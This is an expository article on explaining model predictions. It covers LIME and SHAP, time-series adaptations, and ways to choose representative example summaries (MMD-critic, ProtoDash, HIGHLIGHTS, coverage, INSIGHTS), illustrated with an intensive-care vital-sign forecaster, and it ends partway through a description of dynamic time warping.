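# Combining example summaries with local explanations of model predictions

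## Local and global explanations of a model

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Many of the most accurate models, including deep neural networks, calculate their outputs in too many steps for a person to follow, so people who rely on these models need another way to understand them. Most methods explain one output at a time. Because a model in use produces far more outputs than a person could review, some researchers propose choosing a small set of examples that shows how the model behaves and explaining only the outputs for those examples.

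Our running example comes from intensive care, where bedside monitors record patients' vital signs around the clock. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTFT*, trained a model on hospital records to forecast vital signs such as blood pressure over the next two hours. The model uses the previous twelve hours of data on some 140 clinical variables, in ten-minute steps.

Suppose the model forecasts that a patient's blood pressure will fall. The clinician at the bedside will want to know why it forecasts a fall for this patient at this moment. A colleague deciding whether the unit should use the model at all needs to know how it behaves in general, such as whether it detects sudden drops in time or lags behind them. *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician in the colleague's position, who would not go through the entire dataset and would care more about forecasts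 of sudden drops than about forecasts of stable readings.

The bedside question calls for a *local explanation*, which explains why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. The question about general behaviour calls for a *global explanation*, which explains how a model behaves across all its inputs. Global explanations are harder to produce. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that if a model approximates a complicated function, describing its behaviour everywhere may mean describing that function, which wouldn't make the model easier to understand. Near a single input, however, even a complicated function is often smooth enough for a simple one to approximate it.

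Many explanation methods are also *model-agnostic*, which means they need only the model's inputs and outputs. This is useful when several kinds of model are candidates for the same task. *Short-term vital parameter forecasting in the intensive care unit* (Hinrichs, Roeschl et al., 2024) compared nine forecasting methods, from repeating the last value to recurrent neural networks, and a model-agnostic method could explain any of them in the same terms. LIME and SHAP, two widely used model-agnostic methods, both produce a *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output.

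### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME first represents the input x as a list of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each part that a person would recognise, such as a word in a text, a patch of an image or a stretch of a heart-rate trace. A 1 means the part is left unchanged, and a 0 means it is removed or replaced with something uninformative, such as an average value.

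LIME then perturbs the input. It turns off random subsets of the switches, often thousands of times, converts each pattern of switches z′ back into an ordinary input z, and queries the model for its output f(z). Each perturbed input gets a weight according to its closeness to the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a measure of distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Finally LIME fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the collected outputs by making the weighted squared error as small as possible:

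Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The fitted model g is a *local surrogate*, and its coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation readable by limiting it to K parts, which they choose with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak inputs.

A single explanation can reveal a problem that a model's accuracy does not. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of one message gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

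The surrogate can also be wrong. Its *fidelity*, meaning how closely its predictions match the model's, is low if the model curves sharply even near the chosen input, because a straight line will not fit there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating fidelity on the perturbed inputs and showing the estimate to the user. The choice of parts also limits what the surrogate can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches of the picture on and off will not reveal the reason. A forecaster that responded to the general jitter of a heart-rate trace would be hard to explain for much the same reason. Local fidelity also does not imply fidelity to the whole model, since a feature that matters across most patients may hardly affect the forecast for one of them.

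### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its scores from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP the members are the inputs and the earnings are the model's output. The score of input i is

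φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all inputs, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and f(S) stands for the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score is therefore the average change in the output when input i joins, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

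The scores obey an accounting rule that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ

The term φ₀ is the base value, or baseline, which is the output expected when none of the inputs are known. The scores thus sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive set of scores satisfies this rule and two other conditions: a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

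For example, a model might forecast heart rate as f = 0.7a + 0.3b, where a is the latest reading and b is the reading an hour earlier. The patient's readings are a = 100 and b = 80 beats per minute, and the baseline is 80 for both inputs. The forecast is 94 and the baseline forecast is 80, so the two contributions must add up to 14. Moving a from 80 to 100 adds 0.7 × 20 = 14, whichever input moves first, so a contributes 14. The other input, b, contributes 0 because it already equals its baseline. LIME gives the same answer here because the four on-off patterns produce outputs of 94, 94, 80 and 80, which a linear surrogate with an intercept of 80 and coefficients of 14 and 0 fits exactly.

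The model gives b a weight of 0.3, even though b's contribution to this forecast is zero. With a baseline of 60 for both inputs, the contributions would be 28 and 6. A score describes one input value against one baseline, so a clinician who wanted to know whether the model uses the earlier reading would also have to look at a second patient. This example is simple because the model is additive. If two inputs interact, so that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, the order in which they are added changes how much each contributes, and the Shapley value averages over the possible orders.

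In practice, SHAP has to approximate. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so implementations fill the gaps with values from the data or with averages, usually assuming that the inputs are independent. Vital signs violate this assumption. Mean and systolic blood pressure rise and fall together, so replacing one while keeping the other can describe a patient who could not exist. The number of subsets also doubles with every added input. Kernel SHAP therefore fits a regression like LIME's to a sample of subsets, using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Another approach is to sample orderings of the inputs. Darts, a forecasting library described in *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026), does this by default.

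Scores for many patients can also be combined to address the general question. An earlier paper on the intensive-care forecaster, also titled *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), reports results both for individual patients and for many patients combined. Creatine kinase, an enzyme measured in blood tests, scored highly for several of the model's forecast quantities. In heart-rate forecasts for individual patients, its scores tended to be negative, meaning that it lowered the forecast, but for some patients they were positive. A ranking of average importance leaves out that variation. Eini Porat and colleagues similarly object that averaging over a whole time-series dataset can blur effects specific to particular events.

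### Explaining forecasts from time series

Both methods need some adjustment before they suit a patient's record. Perturbing one reading at a time produces traces that no monitor would record, with one implausible value among ordinary ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, notes that LIME's usual random noise breaks the dependence of each value on earlier ones, and that explanations for adjacent moments can differ drastically even when the model is stable. It is also unclear what "local" should mean here, since a moment's neighbours could be the moments next to it in time or those with a similar past.

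The common remedy is to perturb segments. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) adapts LIME to forecasting in this way. It cuts the input into segments, replaces some with uninformative values, queries the forecaster and fits a linear surrogate to the results. The paper tests six ways of cutting on air-quality and traffic data. Equal segments worked well for inputs of 24 steps, while cutting where the pattern of the series changed abruptly did better for inputs of 72 steps. For one traffic model, no way of cutting seemed to work, perhaps because the model itself forecast badly. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar move from single steps to longer segments in work on classifiers.

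Segments also make SHAP more practical to compute. Twelve hours of heart rate at ten-minute steps is 72 readings, which have 2⁷² possible subsets. One-hour segments reduce this to 12 parts and 4,096 subsets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight segmentation methods on five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments affected explanation quality more than the segmentation method did, and equal-length segments were often the best choice. The study tested classifiers, so applying its results to forecasters is an inference.

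A classifier assigns a whole series to a category, so an explainer usually has one probability to account for, whereas a forecaster returns a series of numbers. Hinrichs and colleagues trained neural networks on several vital signs at once to forecast six of them at 24 horizons, from 5 to 120 minutes ahead. That makes 144 numbers at every update, and the reasons for the value five minutes ahead may differ from those for the value two hours ahead. Some intensive-care models fall between classification and forecasting. The model in *ICare-DT*, by Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), forecasts events. For each of four vital signs, it gives the probability that the sign will cross an average level before the patient dies or leaves the unit.

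*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) scores every combination of variable and time step separately for each forecast step, to show both when an input acts and how its influence changes over the forecast. With 14 weather variables over 24 hours, there are 336 combinations and 2³³⁶ subsets of them, so the method samples orderings instead of evaluating every subset. The scores divide up the forecast's error, which nobody can calculate until the outcome is known. In that form, the method is better suited to reviewing the model afterwards than to making decisions at the bedside, though Zhao and colleagues also tested a variant that scores the prediction itself.

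Local explanations also depend on the number of *channels*, the variables recorded together. If a model forecasts heart rate from past heart rate alone, a local explanation can only identify which stretches of the trace influenced the forecast. With several channels, it must also identify which channels did, and there can be many of them; the model of Li and colleagues has 161. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) shortens the list by grouping channels that depend on one another statistically and scoring each group over a segment of time. Hospitals have reason to want multichannel models even though they are harder to explain, since a multichannel recurrent network did best overall in the comparison by Hinrichs and colleagues.

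### Selecting first, explaining afterwards

A local explainer covers one *window* at a time, meaning a short stretch of the series around one time point. Eini Porat and colleagues propose choosing a few windows first and running the explainer only on those. The chosen windows, shown with the model's forecasts, form an *example summary*. In their user study, a summary had six examples.

Explaining six windows instead of 100,000 saves a lot of computation. If an explainer needs 2,000 model queries per window, six windows take 12,000 queries and 100,000 windows take 200 million. At a thousandth of a second per query, that is 12 seconds compared with more than two days. Real explainers can need more queries than this; Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbed inputs per explanation, which took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one output of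 a large image network took about ten minutes. At that rate, six explanations take an hour and 100,000 take nearly two years. Those timings date from 2016, but the ratio between the two totals does not depend on the hardware.

A set of 100,000 windows is also not large. The eICU database, a public collection of American intensive-care records, stores heart rate as five-minute medians. It holds about 146 million heart-rate values, an average of 759 for each stay that has any, according to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018). With one window per value, 100,000 windows cover about 132 stays.

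Faster explainers weaken the argument about computing time. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, built a forecaster that produces SHAP explanations in under a second, several orders of magnitude faster than sampling orderings. At that speed, 100,000 explanations would take little more than a day. But the speed comes from the forecaster's design, so a hospital with a different model would have to replace that model to benefit.

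The reader's time is a firmer constraint. At one minute per explanation, reading six takes six minutes and reading 100,000 takes more than forty working weeks. Seppäläinen and colleagues observe that one explanation per data point soon overwhelms users, even with only hundreds of explanations.

LIME's own selection step chooses among explanations that the explainer has already produced, so it saves reading time but not queries. To save both, a front end has to choose from the windows and forecasts alone. It leaves the other 99,994 windows unexplained, so how useful the six explanations are as a guide to the model depends on the rule that picked them.

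## Typical, important and diverse examples

A representative set of windows could contain the most common ones, the ones with the most at stake, or ones that are all different from each other. Researchers have written selection rules for each of these meanings, and the rules often produce different sets.

To illustrate the disagreement with an invented dataset, suppose a hospital has 1,000 windows of blood-pressure readings, of which 950 are quiet, 30 contain slow rises, 15 contain sudden drops and 5 contain sensor faults. If a clinician draws six at random, all six will be quiet about 73.5% of the time, and at least one will contain a sudden drop only about 9% of the time. The clinician would have to read about 142 random windows to have a 90% chance of seeing a sudden drop.

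### Typical examples

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, a well-known method for finding typical examples. MMD-critic picks *prototypes*, which resemble much of the data, and then *criticisms*, which the prototypes represent badly. Kim and colleagues included criticisms because people tend to over-generalise from typical cases.

The method needs a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which has the same form as LIME's weights. It equals 1 for identical examples, and γ sets how fast it falls with distance.

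Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses these similarities to measure how far a chosen set is from the whole dataset. If the dataset has n examples x and the chosen set has m prototypes s, then

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, sⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The similarities within the dataset stay the same whatever the method chooses, so making MMD² small amounts to making this quantity large:

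J = (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, sⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, calls the two parts "relevancy" and "redundancy". A prototype raises J by resembling the data and lowers it by resembling the other prototypes.

There are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six windows from 1,000, so MMD-critic searches greedily, adding whichever window raises J the most at each step. Under strict conditions, this is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible J. In the version that Jitkrittum presents, the similarity between two different examples can be at most roughly 1/n³ of an example's similarity to itself. For 1,000 windows that is about a billionth, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the kernel gives any two different windows a noticeable similarity, though the greedy search may still do well.

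The simplest kernel for the hospital's windows equals 1 for two windows of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, six quiet windows give J = 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. Replacing one of them with a slow rise lowers J to 0.87, because MMD-critic weights all prototypes equally, so one rise in six would represent 17% of the data, while rises make up only 3%. The search therefore picks six quiet windows and would not add a slow rise until the thirteenth prototype.

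The criticisms are supposed to fill this gap. MMD-critic finds them with the *witness function*, which compares an example's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes:

h(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, sⱼ)

It picks the set of criticisms C with the largest value of

Σ |h(x)| + log det K

where the sum runs over the examples in C and K is the table of similarities between them. The determinant of K is close to zero if two criticisms are nearly identical, which makes its logarithm a large negative number, so the second term keeps the criticisms different from one another.

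With six quiet prototypes, h is 0.03 for a slow rise, 0.015 for a sudden drop, 0.005 for a sensor fault and −0.05 for a quiet window. Since the rule ignores the sign, the first criticism is another quiet window, followed by a rise, a drop and a fault. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes a version that keeps the sign, which would start with the rise. Either way, the rarer kinds appear from most to least common, regardless of which ones a clinician thinks matter.

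Kim and colleagues ran a small pilot study, and Jitkrittum reproduces their account. Four participants (three, according to the charts in Kim and colleagues' slides) looked at a picture of an animal and chose which of six groups it belonged to, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time when prototypes and criticisms illustrated each group, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random images, and 56% when they had to look through a hundred or more images per group. They were fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 minutes when criticisms were included. With so few people, the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance. The participants were also learning about a collection of images rather than a model.

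Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, dropped the requirement that all prototypes count equally. Their method gives each prototype a weight w of zero or more, and looks for the prototypes and weights that maximise

l(w) = Σ wⱼ μⱼ − ½ Σ wᵢ wⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where μⱼ is the average similarity between prototype sⱼ and the whole dataset. These are relevancy and redundancy again, now with weights. At each step ProtoDash calculates, for every remaining candidate xⱼ,

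gⱼ = μⱼ − Σ wᵢ k(sᵢ, xⱼ)

which is how fast l would increase if that candidate's weight started to grow from zero. It adds the candidate with the highest g and refits all the weights. The formula for g is the witness function with fitted weights in place of 1/m, so ProtoDash always adds the example that the existing prototypes under-represent the most.

Free weights change the hospital's summary a lot. With the same-kind kernel, ProtoDash picks one quiet window with a weight of 0.95, one slow rise with 0.03, one sudden drop with 0.015 and one sensor fault with 0.005. These four windows fully represent the data, and their weights show how common each kind is. But this result depends on the kernel. If different windows of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the first six picks are five quiet windows and one slow rise, because the small differences among the 950 quiet windows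 outweigh all 15 sudden drops.

ProtoDash can also choose examples from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used it to find a retailer's regular customers who most resembled the members of its loyalty scheme. Of the 100 with the highest weights, 83 became members the following year. Fewer than 10,000 of the retailer's roughly 80 million customers had become members the year before. A hospital could use the same feature to find the windows in the training data of a vendor's forecaster that are most like those of its own patients.

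Later work made the search for typical examples faster. *SPOT* (2021) uses optimal transport, which measures how far the data points would have to move to match the prototypes. On ImageNet, a large image collection, it took 55 seconds on average, compared with 911 for ProtoDash and 711 for MMD-critic, and its prototypes classified new images more accurately. MMD-critic is still used, for instance in *TraNCE* (2025), to select training images that illustrate the concepts an image classifier has learned.

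Typical examples are useful when the goal is an average over all the data, since rare windows should have little effect on it. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) uses kernel thinning, a related way of compressing a dataset, to choose the data for calculating explanations such as SHAP's. The results were more accurate and less variable than with random samples.

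The clinician, though, wants to know about a forecaster, and neither MMD-critic nor ProtoDash uses the forecaster's outputs unless they are included in each example. Otherwise, two very different forecasters could receive the same summary. Eini Porat and colleagues similarly object that prototypes summarise the distribution of the data and not the events that are important to a model.

One remedy is to measure similarity through the model itself, which Kim and colleagues suggested as future work. *Alike Parts* (2026) describes how to do this for models made of many decision trees, where two examples count as similar if they often end up in the same leaves. A method called A-PETE then automates the choice of prototypes using this measure. The measure does not work for neural networks because it relies on the internal structure of the trees.

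### Important examples

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) chooses examples by how much is at stake in them rather than how common they are. It aims to show people how an *agent* behaves, where an agent is a program that takes a series of actions in an environment such as a game or a road. Most of what an agent does is dull. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and people would learn little from watching it wait about how it would react to a pedestrian.

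Agents trained by reinforcement learning often estimate a Q-value, written Q(s, a), for each action a available in a state s. It is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual. HIGHLIGHTS scores the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If a car is approaching its exit on a motorway, taking the exit might be worth 10 and missing it 4, so the importance is 6. On a stretch where every lane leads to the same place, the values might all lie between 9 and 10, so the importance would be at most 1.

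HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips, each showing an important state with what came before and after it. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if the new state is more important. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games, with a minimum gap between clips to prevent overlap.

The summaries showed three agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose which one should play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

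The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. At those odds, someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. Among the individual pairs of agents, the advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and that the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips. The first clips were misleading for the weakest and strongest agents, apparently because the strongest agent took more risks early on.

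Participants' confidence did not match their accuracy. For the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

Amir and Amir point out that the importance score can be inflated by terrible actions that an agent would never consider, and that a badly trained agent may misjudge which states matter. A summary of important states also doesn't show how often those states occur. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that such scores favour extreme behaviour, which it considers useful in high-stakes settings. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that these summaries can make two agents hard to compare, because if both act alike in the important states, their summaries may look alike even when one is far better overall.

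A forecaster takes no actions and has no Q-values, so someone has to supply another measure of importance, such as the utility functions that Eini Porat and colleagues use. Suppose a clinician scores the sudden drops at about 10, the slow rises at about 5, the quiet windows at about 1 and the sensor faults at 0. The six highest-scoring windows would all be sudden drops. They may be nearly identical, and the clinician would learn nothing about how the forecaster handles the other 985 windows. An automatic score that measured only how steeply the pressure falls could do worse, because it might rank a window from a loose sensor above one from a bleeding patient.

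### Diverse examples

The obvious way to avoid selecting six similar drops is to select for *diversity*, meaning how much the examples differ from one another. A simple way to maximise it is to start with one window and repeatedly add the window that is furthest from its nearest already chosen window.

Used alone, this rule tends to select errors. Suppose quiet windows average 80 mmHg, slow rises 100 and sudden drops 55, while the five faulty windows average 0, 150, 200, 250 and 300. Starting from a quiet window, the rule adds the faults at 300, 200 and 0, in that order. The remaining faults, at 150 and 250, are each 50 away from their nearest chosen window. A sudden drop is only 25 away from the quiet window and a slow rise only 20, so the last two places also go to faults, and the final set has one quiet window and all five sensor faults.

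Amir and Amir combined diversity with importance in a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The variant differs from HIGHLIGHTS only in that it compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary. If the new state is more important, it replaces the similar one. A moderately important state can stay in the summary because the algorithm compares it only with states that resemble it.

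When HIGHLIGHTS-DIV processes the hospital's windows in random order, using the clinician's scores and the same distances, its summary usually starts with six quiet windows. The first sudden drop replaces one of them. Each later drop replaces the drop already in the summary only if it scores higher, so only the highest-scoring drop remains. The same happens with the slow rises, while the faults never score high enough to enter. The final summary contains one drop, one rise and four quiet windows.

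However, the order can matter. A sensor fault has about a 3% chance of being among the first six windows, which enter without any comparison. If it is, it may stay permanently, because ordinary windows are closer to the others and never replace it.

Amir and Amir's second experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, using the same agents and 48 participants. For the hardest pair, the agents trained on 200 and 400 games, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often said they had seen a ghost catch the weaker agent, or the stronger one eat ghosts. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS did not differ significantly on the easier pairs. Both beat random clips, with odds ratios of 5.2 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.1 for HIGHLIGHTS.

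These results are good evidence that the choice of examples affects what people learn from them, at least in a game where success and failure are easy to see. Anyone watching a clip can tell when Pac-Man is eaten, but judging a blood-pressure forecast takes more skill and requires seeing what the pressure actually did.

### Coverage and reconstruction

More recent work has tried to avoid redundant examples without favouring outliers. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studies how to choose a few training documents to explain one output of a language model. Existing systems often show the documents estimated to have influenced the output most, but these tend to be redundant or outliers that score highly for almost any output. Rewarding diversity can favour outliers even more.

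Schoenegger and Roth judged each selection by how well it could reconstruct the output's gradient, which describes how training on that output would change the model. Common selection strategies often scored worse than picking documents at random. Their own strategy is based on *coverage*, here meaning how well the selected examples stand in for all the candidates:

F(S) = Σ max sim(i, j)

The formula sums each candidate i's similarity to its closest selected example j. The sum increases little when we add an outlier, which is similar to almost no other candidate, or a near-copy of an example already selected.

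On the hospital's windows, this rule's first four picks include one of each kind, even with the kernel that gave ProtoDash five quiet windows out of six. When two windows of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, the first quiet window adds 855 to F, but a second one adds only 0.1. The first slow rise adds 27, the first sudden drop 14 and the first sensor fault 5, so the rule picks all three before a second quiet window.

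Schoenegger and Roth apply coverage only to the 100 most influential documents, and can adjust the balance between coverage and influence. A hospital could do something similar with importance scores. Its shortlist of 100 windows would have all 15 drops, all 30 rises, 55 quiet windows and no faults, and the first three picks would be a drop, a rise and a quiet window. This extrapolates from their method, which they tested on language models without asking users whether the selected documents helped.

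Some researchers define a good summary of an agent as one from which someone could work out the agent's behaviour. *Trust me on this* (2025) scores each candidate summary by training new networks only on its clips and checking how well they estimate the original agent's Q-values in held-out situations. It also scores summaries by training a classifier to imitate the agent's actions, which may be closer to what a human viewer does. A paper on Bayesian policy summarisation in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also considers what the viewer probably already believes.

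One could train a simple copy of a forecaster on the six selected windows and test it on the other 994. If the test averaged the error over all 994, quiet windows would dominate the score, and the highest-scoring summary might again contain few drops or none. The hospital would still have to judge importance by deciding how much an error during a drop should count.

Other recent summaries don't use selected clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes an agent's behaviour in text and uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses diagrams to show which agents in a team complete which tasks and in what order. These diagrams helped people answer questions about the team. A text or diagram may give a better overview than six clips, but it doesn't provide specific cases to run a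 local explainer on.

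## How INSIGHTS selects examples for forecasting models

In May 2026, Eini Porat and colleagues published INSIGHTS, a method that combines importance and diversity when choosing time-series examples. The user supplies recorded series, the number of examples to show, and one or more *utility functions*, which score how important a window of a series is to the user. INSIGHTS cuts the series into windows, scores every window with each utility function, and sorts the windows into one queue per function. It then fills the summary one example at a time, taking a few high-scoring windows from a queue and keeping the one that differs most from the examples already chosen.

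### Scoring the windows

The utility functions for vital signs come from research on what intensive-care clinicians want from prediction models. In *Tell me something interesting* (Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues), clinicians marked stretches of vital-sign recordings and ranked how much they would want a prediction in different situations. They cared most about values outside the normal range, overall trends, and sudden departures from a trend. *Aiming for Relevance* (Eini-Porat, Eytan and Shalit, 2024) turned these three concerns into formulas for grading forecasts. Each formula compares a forecast with what happened.

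The normal-range formula uses a curve that is low inside the range and high outside it. With the same steepness on both sides, the curve is

R(y) = L / (1 + e^(−k(y − h))) + L / (1 + e^(k(y − l)))

where y is the reading, l and h are the lower and upper limits of the range, L is the highest possible score and k sets how steeply the curve rises near the limits. If ŷ is the forecast, its cost is |R(y) − R(ŷ)|.

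If a hospital sets the limits for blood pressure at 65 and 100 mmHg, with L = 10 and k = 0.2, a reading of 80 scores 0.7, a reading of 55 scores 8.8 and a reading of 40 scores 9.9. When the pressure falls to 55, a forecast of 80 is therefore off by about 8 points, but a forecast of 40 is off by only about 1. The curve flattens at the extremes because clinicians already regard a patient at 55 as needing attention, so a lower reading changes little.

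The trend formula compares Y, the slope of the actual readings, with Ŷ, the slope according to the forecast:

w_l · max(Ŷ − Y, 0)² + w_h · max(Y − Ŷ, 0)²

The two weights allow an unexpected fall to count for more than an unexpected rise. Squaring the errors in the slope makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

For sudden changes of trend, the formula also uses Y′, the slope of the preceding readings alone. This is the trend that someone would expect after drawing a straight line through the recent past:

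(Y′ − Y)² · |y − ŷ|

The cost is high when the forecast is wrong at a moment when the trend has just changed.

INSIGHTS scores only the recorded series, not the forecasts, so the model has no influence on which windows are selected. The three formulas then reduce to roughly R(y) for the range, the weighted square of Y for the trend, and (Y′ − Y)² for a change of trend. With a weight of 1, a pressure that falls by 3 mmHg per reading throughout has a trend score of 9 and a change-of-trend score of 0. If the pressure first rises by 1 mmHg per reading and then drops so sharply that the overall slope is −3, the trend score is still 9 but the change-of-trend score is 16.

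There is some evidence that these formulas capture what clinicians care about. For *Aiming for Relevance*, three residents and a nurse marked 94 stretches of heart-rate recordings they considered important to predict. On those stretches, a neural network trained with all three formulas had an average error of 1.28, compared with 1.49 for a network trained only to reduce squared error (p = 0.056). Over the whole recordings, the errors were nearly the same (1.17 and 1.21). The change-of-trend formula has the weakest basis of the three. Clinicians often mentioned such changes, but the earlier study did not measure how their interest varied with the size of the change.

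Someone still has to choose the formulas and their settings by hand, and Eini Porat and colleagues say that INSIGHTS captures the important events when the utility functions suit the domain. A reasonable choice can still go wrong, as in the invented hospital from the previous section. Using the average pressure for each kind of window and the settings above, quiet windows score 0.7 for range, slow rises 5.0 and sudden drops 8.8. The five sensor faults, with averages from 0 to 300 mmHg, all score almost exactly 10 and rank first. They also differ greatly from one another, so the later diversity check would not remove them. The hospital would need to filter out impossible readings before running INSIGHTS.

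### Queues and candidates

Each queue ranks the windows by one utility, from highest to lowest. Keeping the queues separate avoids adding scores with different scales. The range score in the example cannot exceed 10, but a squared slope has no upper limit, so a few steep trends could outweigh everything else in a combined score.

The queues also have an order, which determines which utility supplies the candidates for each place in the summary. If three queues take equal turns, each fills two places in a summary of six examples. The order affects the result because INSIGHTS compares each new example with the earlier ones. The first example has no earlier ones to be compared with, so only its utility can distinguish it from the other candidates.

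For each later place in the summary, INSIGHTS lists high-scoring candidates and finds each one's distance to the most similar window already in the summary. It then adds the candidate with the largest distance. In the following invented example, the summary already has two windows.

| Candidate | Utility | Distance to first window | Distance to second window | Nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
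| A | 9 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 8 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| C | 7 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

INSIGHTS chooses B. Candidate A has the highest utility, but utility no longer matters once the candidates are on the list, and A is almost a copy of the first window. Candidate C has the largest average distance, 8.0 compared with 7.3 for B, but it is closer to the second window than B is to either window.

The length of the list therefore sets the balance between importance and diversity. If the list held only one candidate, INSIGHTS would take the highest-scoring window each time and could select six similar drops. If it held every window, INSIGHTS would choose the most unusual ones, as the farthest-first rule did when it selected all five sensor faults. The list needs to be longer when windows overlap, because one dramatic drop can appear in dozens of windows that start a few minutes apart, and those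 windows may fill the top of the queue.

Users can also ask for some windows of median importance. In the invented hospital, these would be quiet windows under any sensible utility function. They show how the forecaster handles routine readings, which a summary of only emergencies would leave out.

### Dynamic time warping

INSIGHTS needs a distance measure that gives a small distance between windows containing the same event at different times. Suppose one window has readings of 80, 55, 80 and 80 mmHg, and another has 80, 80, 55 and 80. Both contain the same brief drop, one reading apart. Adding up the differences position by position gives a distance of 0 + 25 + 25 + 0 = 50. The first window is only 25 away from a flat window of 80s, so by this measure it is closer to a window with no drop than to one with the same drop one reading later.

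*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) allows for such shifts by stretching the series in time. As *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime* (Boneh, Golan and Kociumaka, 2026) defines it, we may repeat any reading in either series as often as we like, as long as the two series end up with the same length. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference we can reach. If we repeat the first 80 in the first window and the last 80 in the second, both become 80, 80, 55, 80, 80, so their distance is 0. The flat window is still 25 away from either of them, because the 55 has to line up with an 80.

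A computer doesn't need to try every way of stretching the series. It fills in a table in which the entry for row i and column j is the DTW distance between the first i readings of one series, a, and the first j readings of the other, b:

C(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min[ C(i−1, j−1), C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) ]

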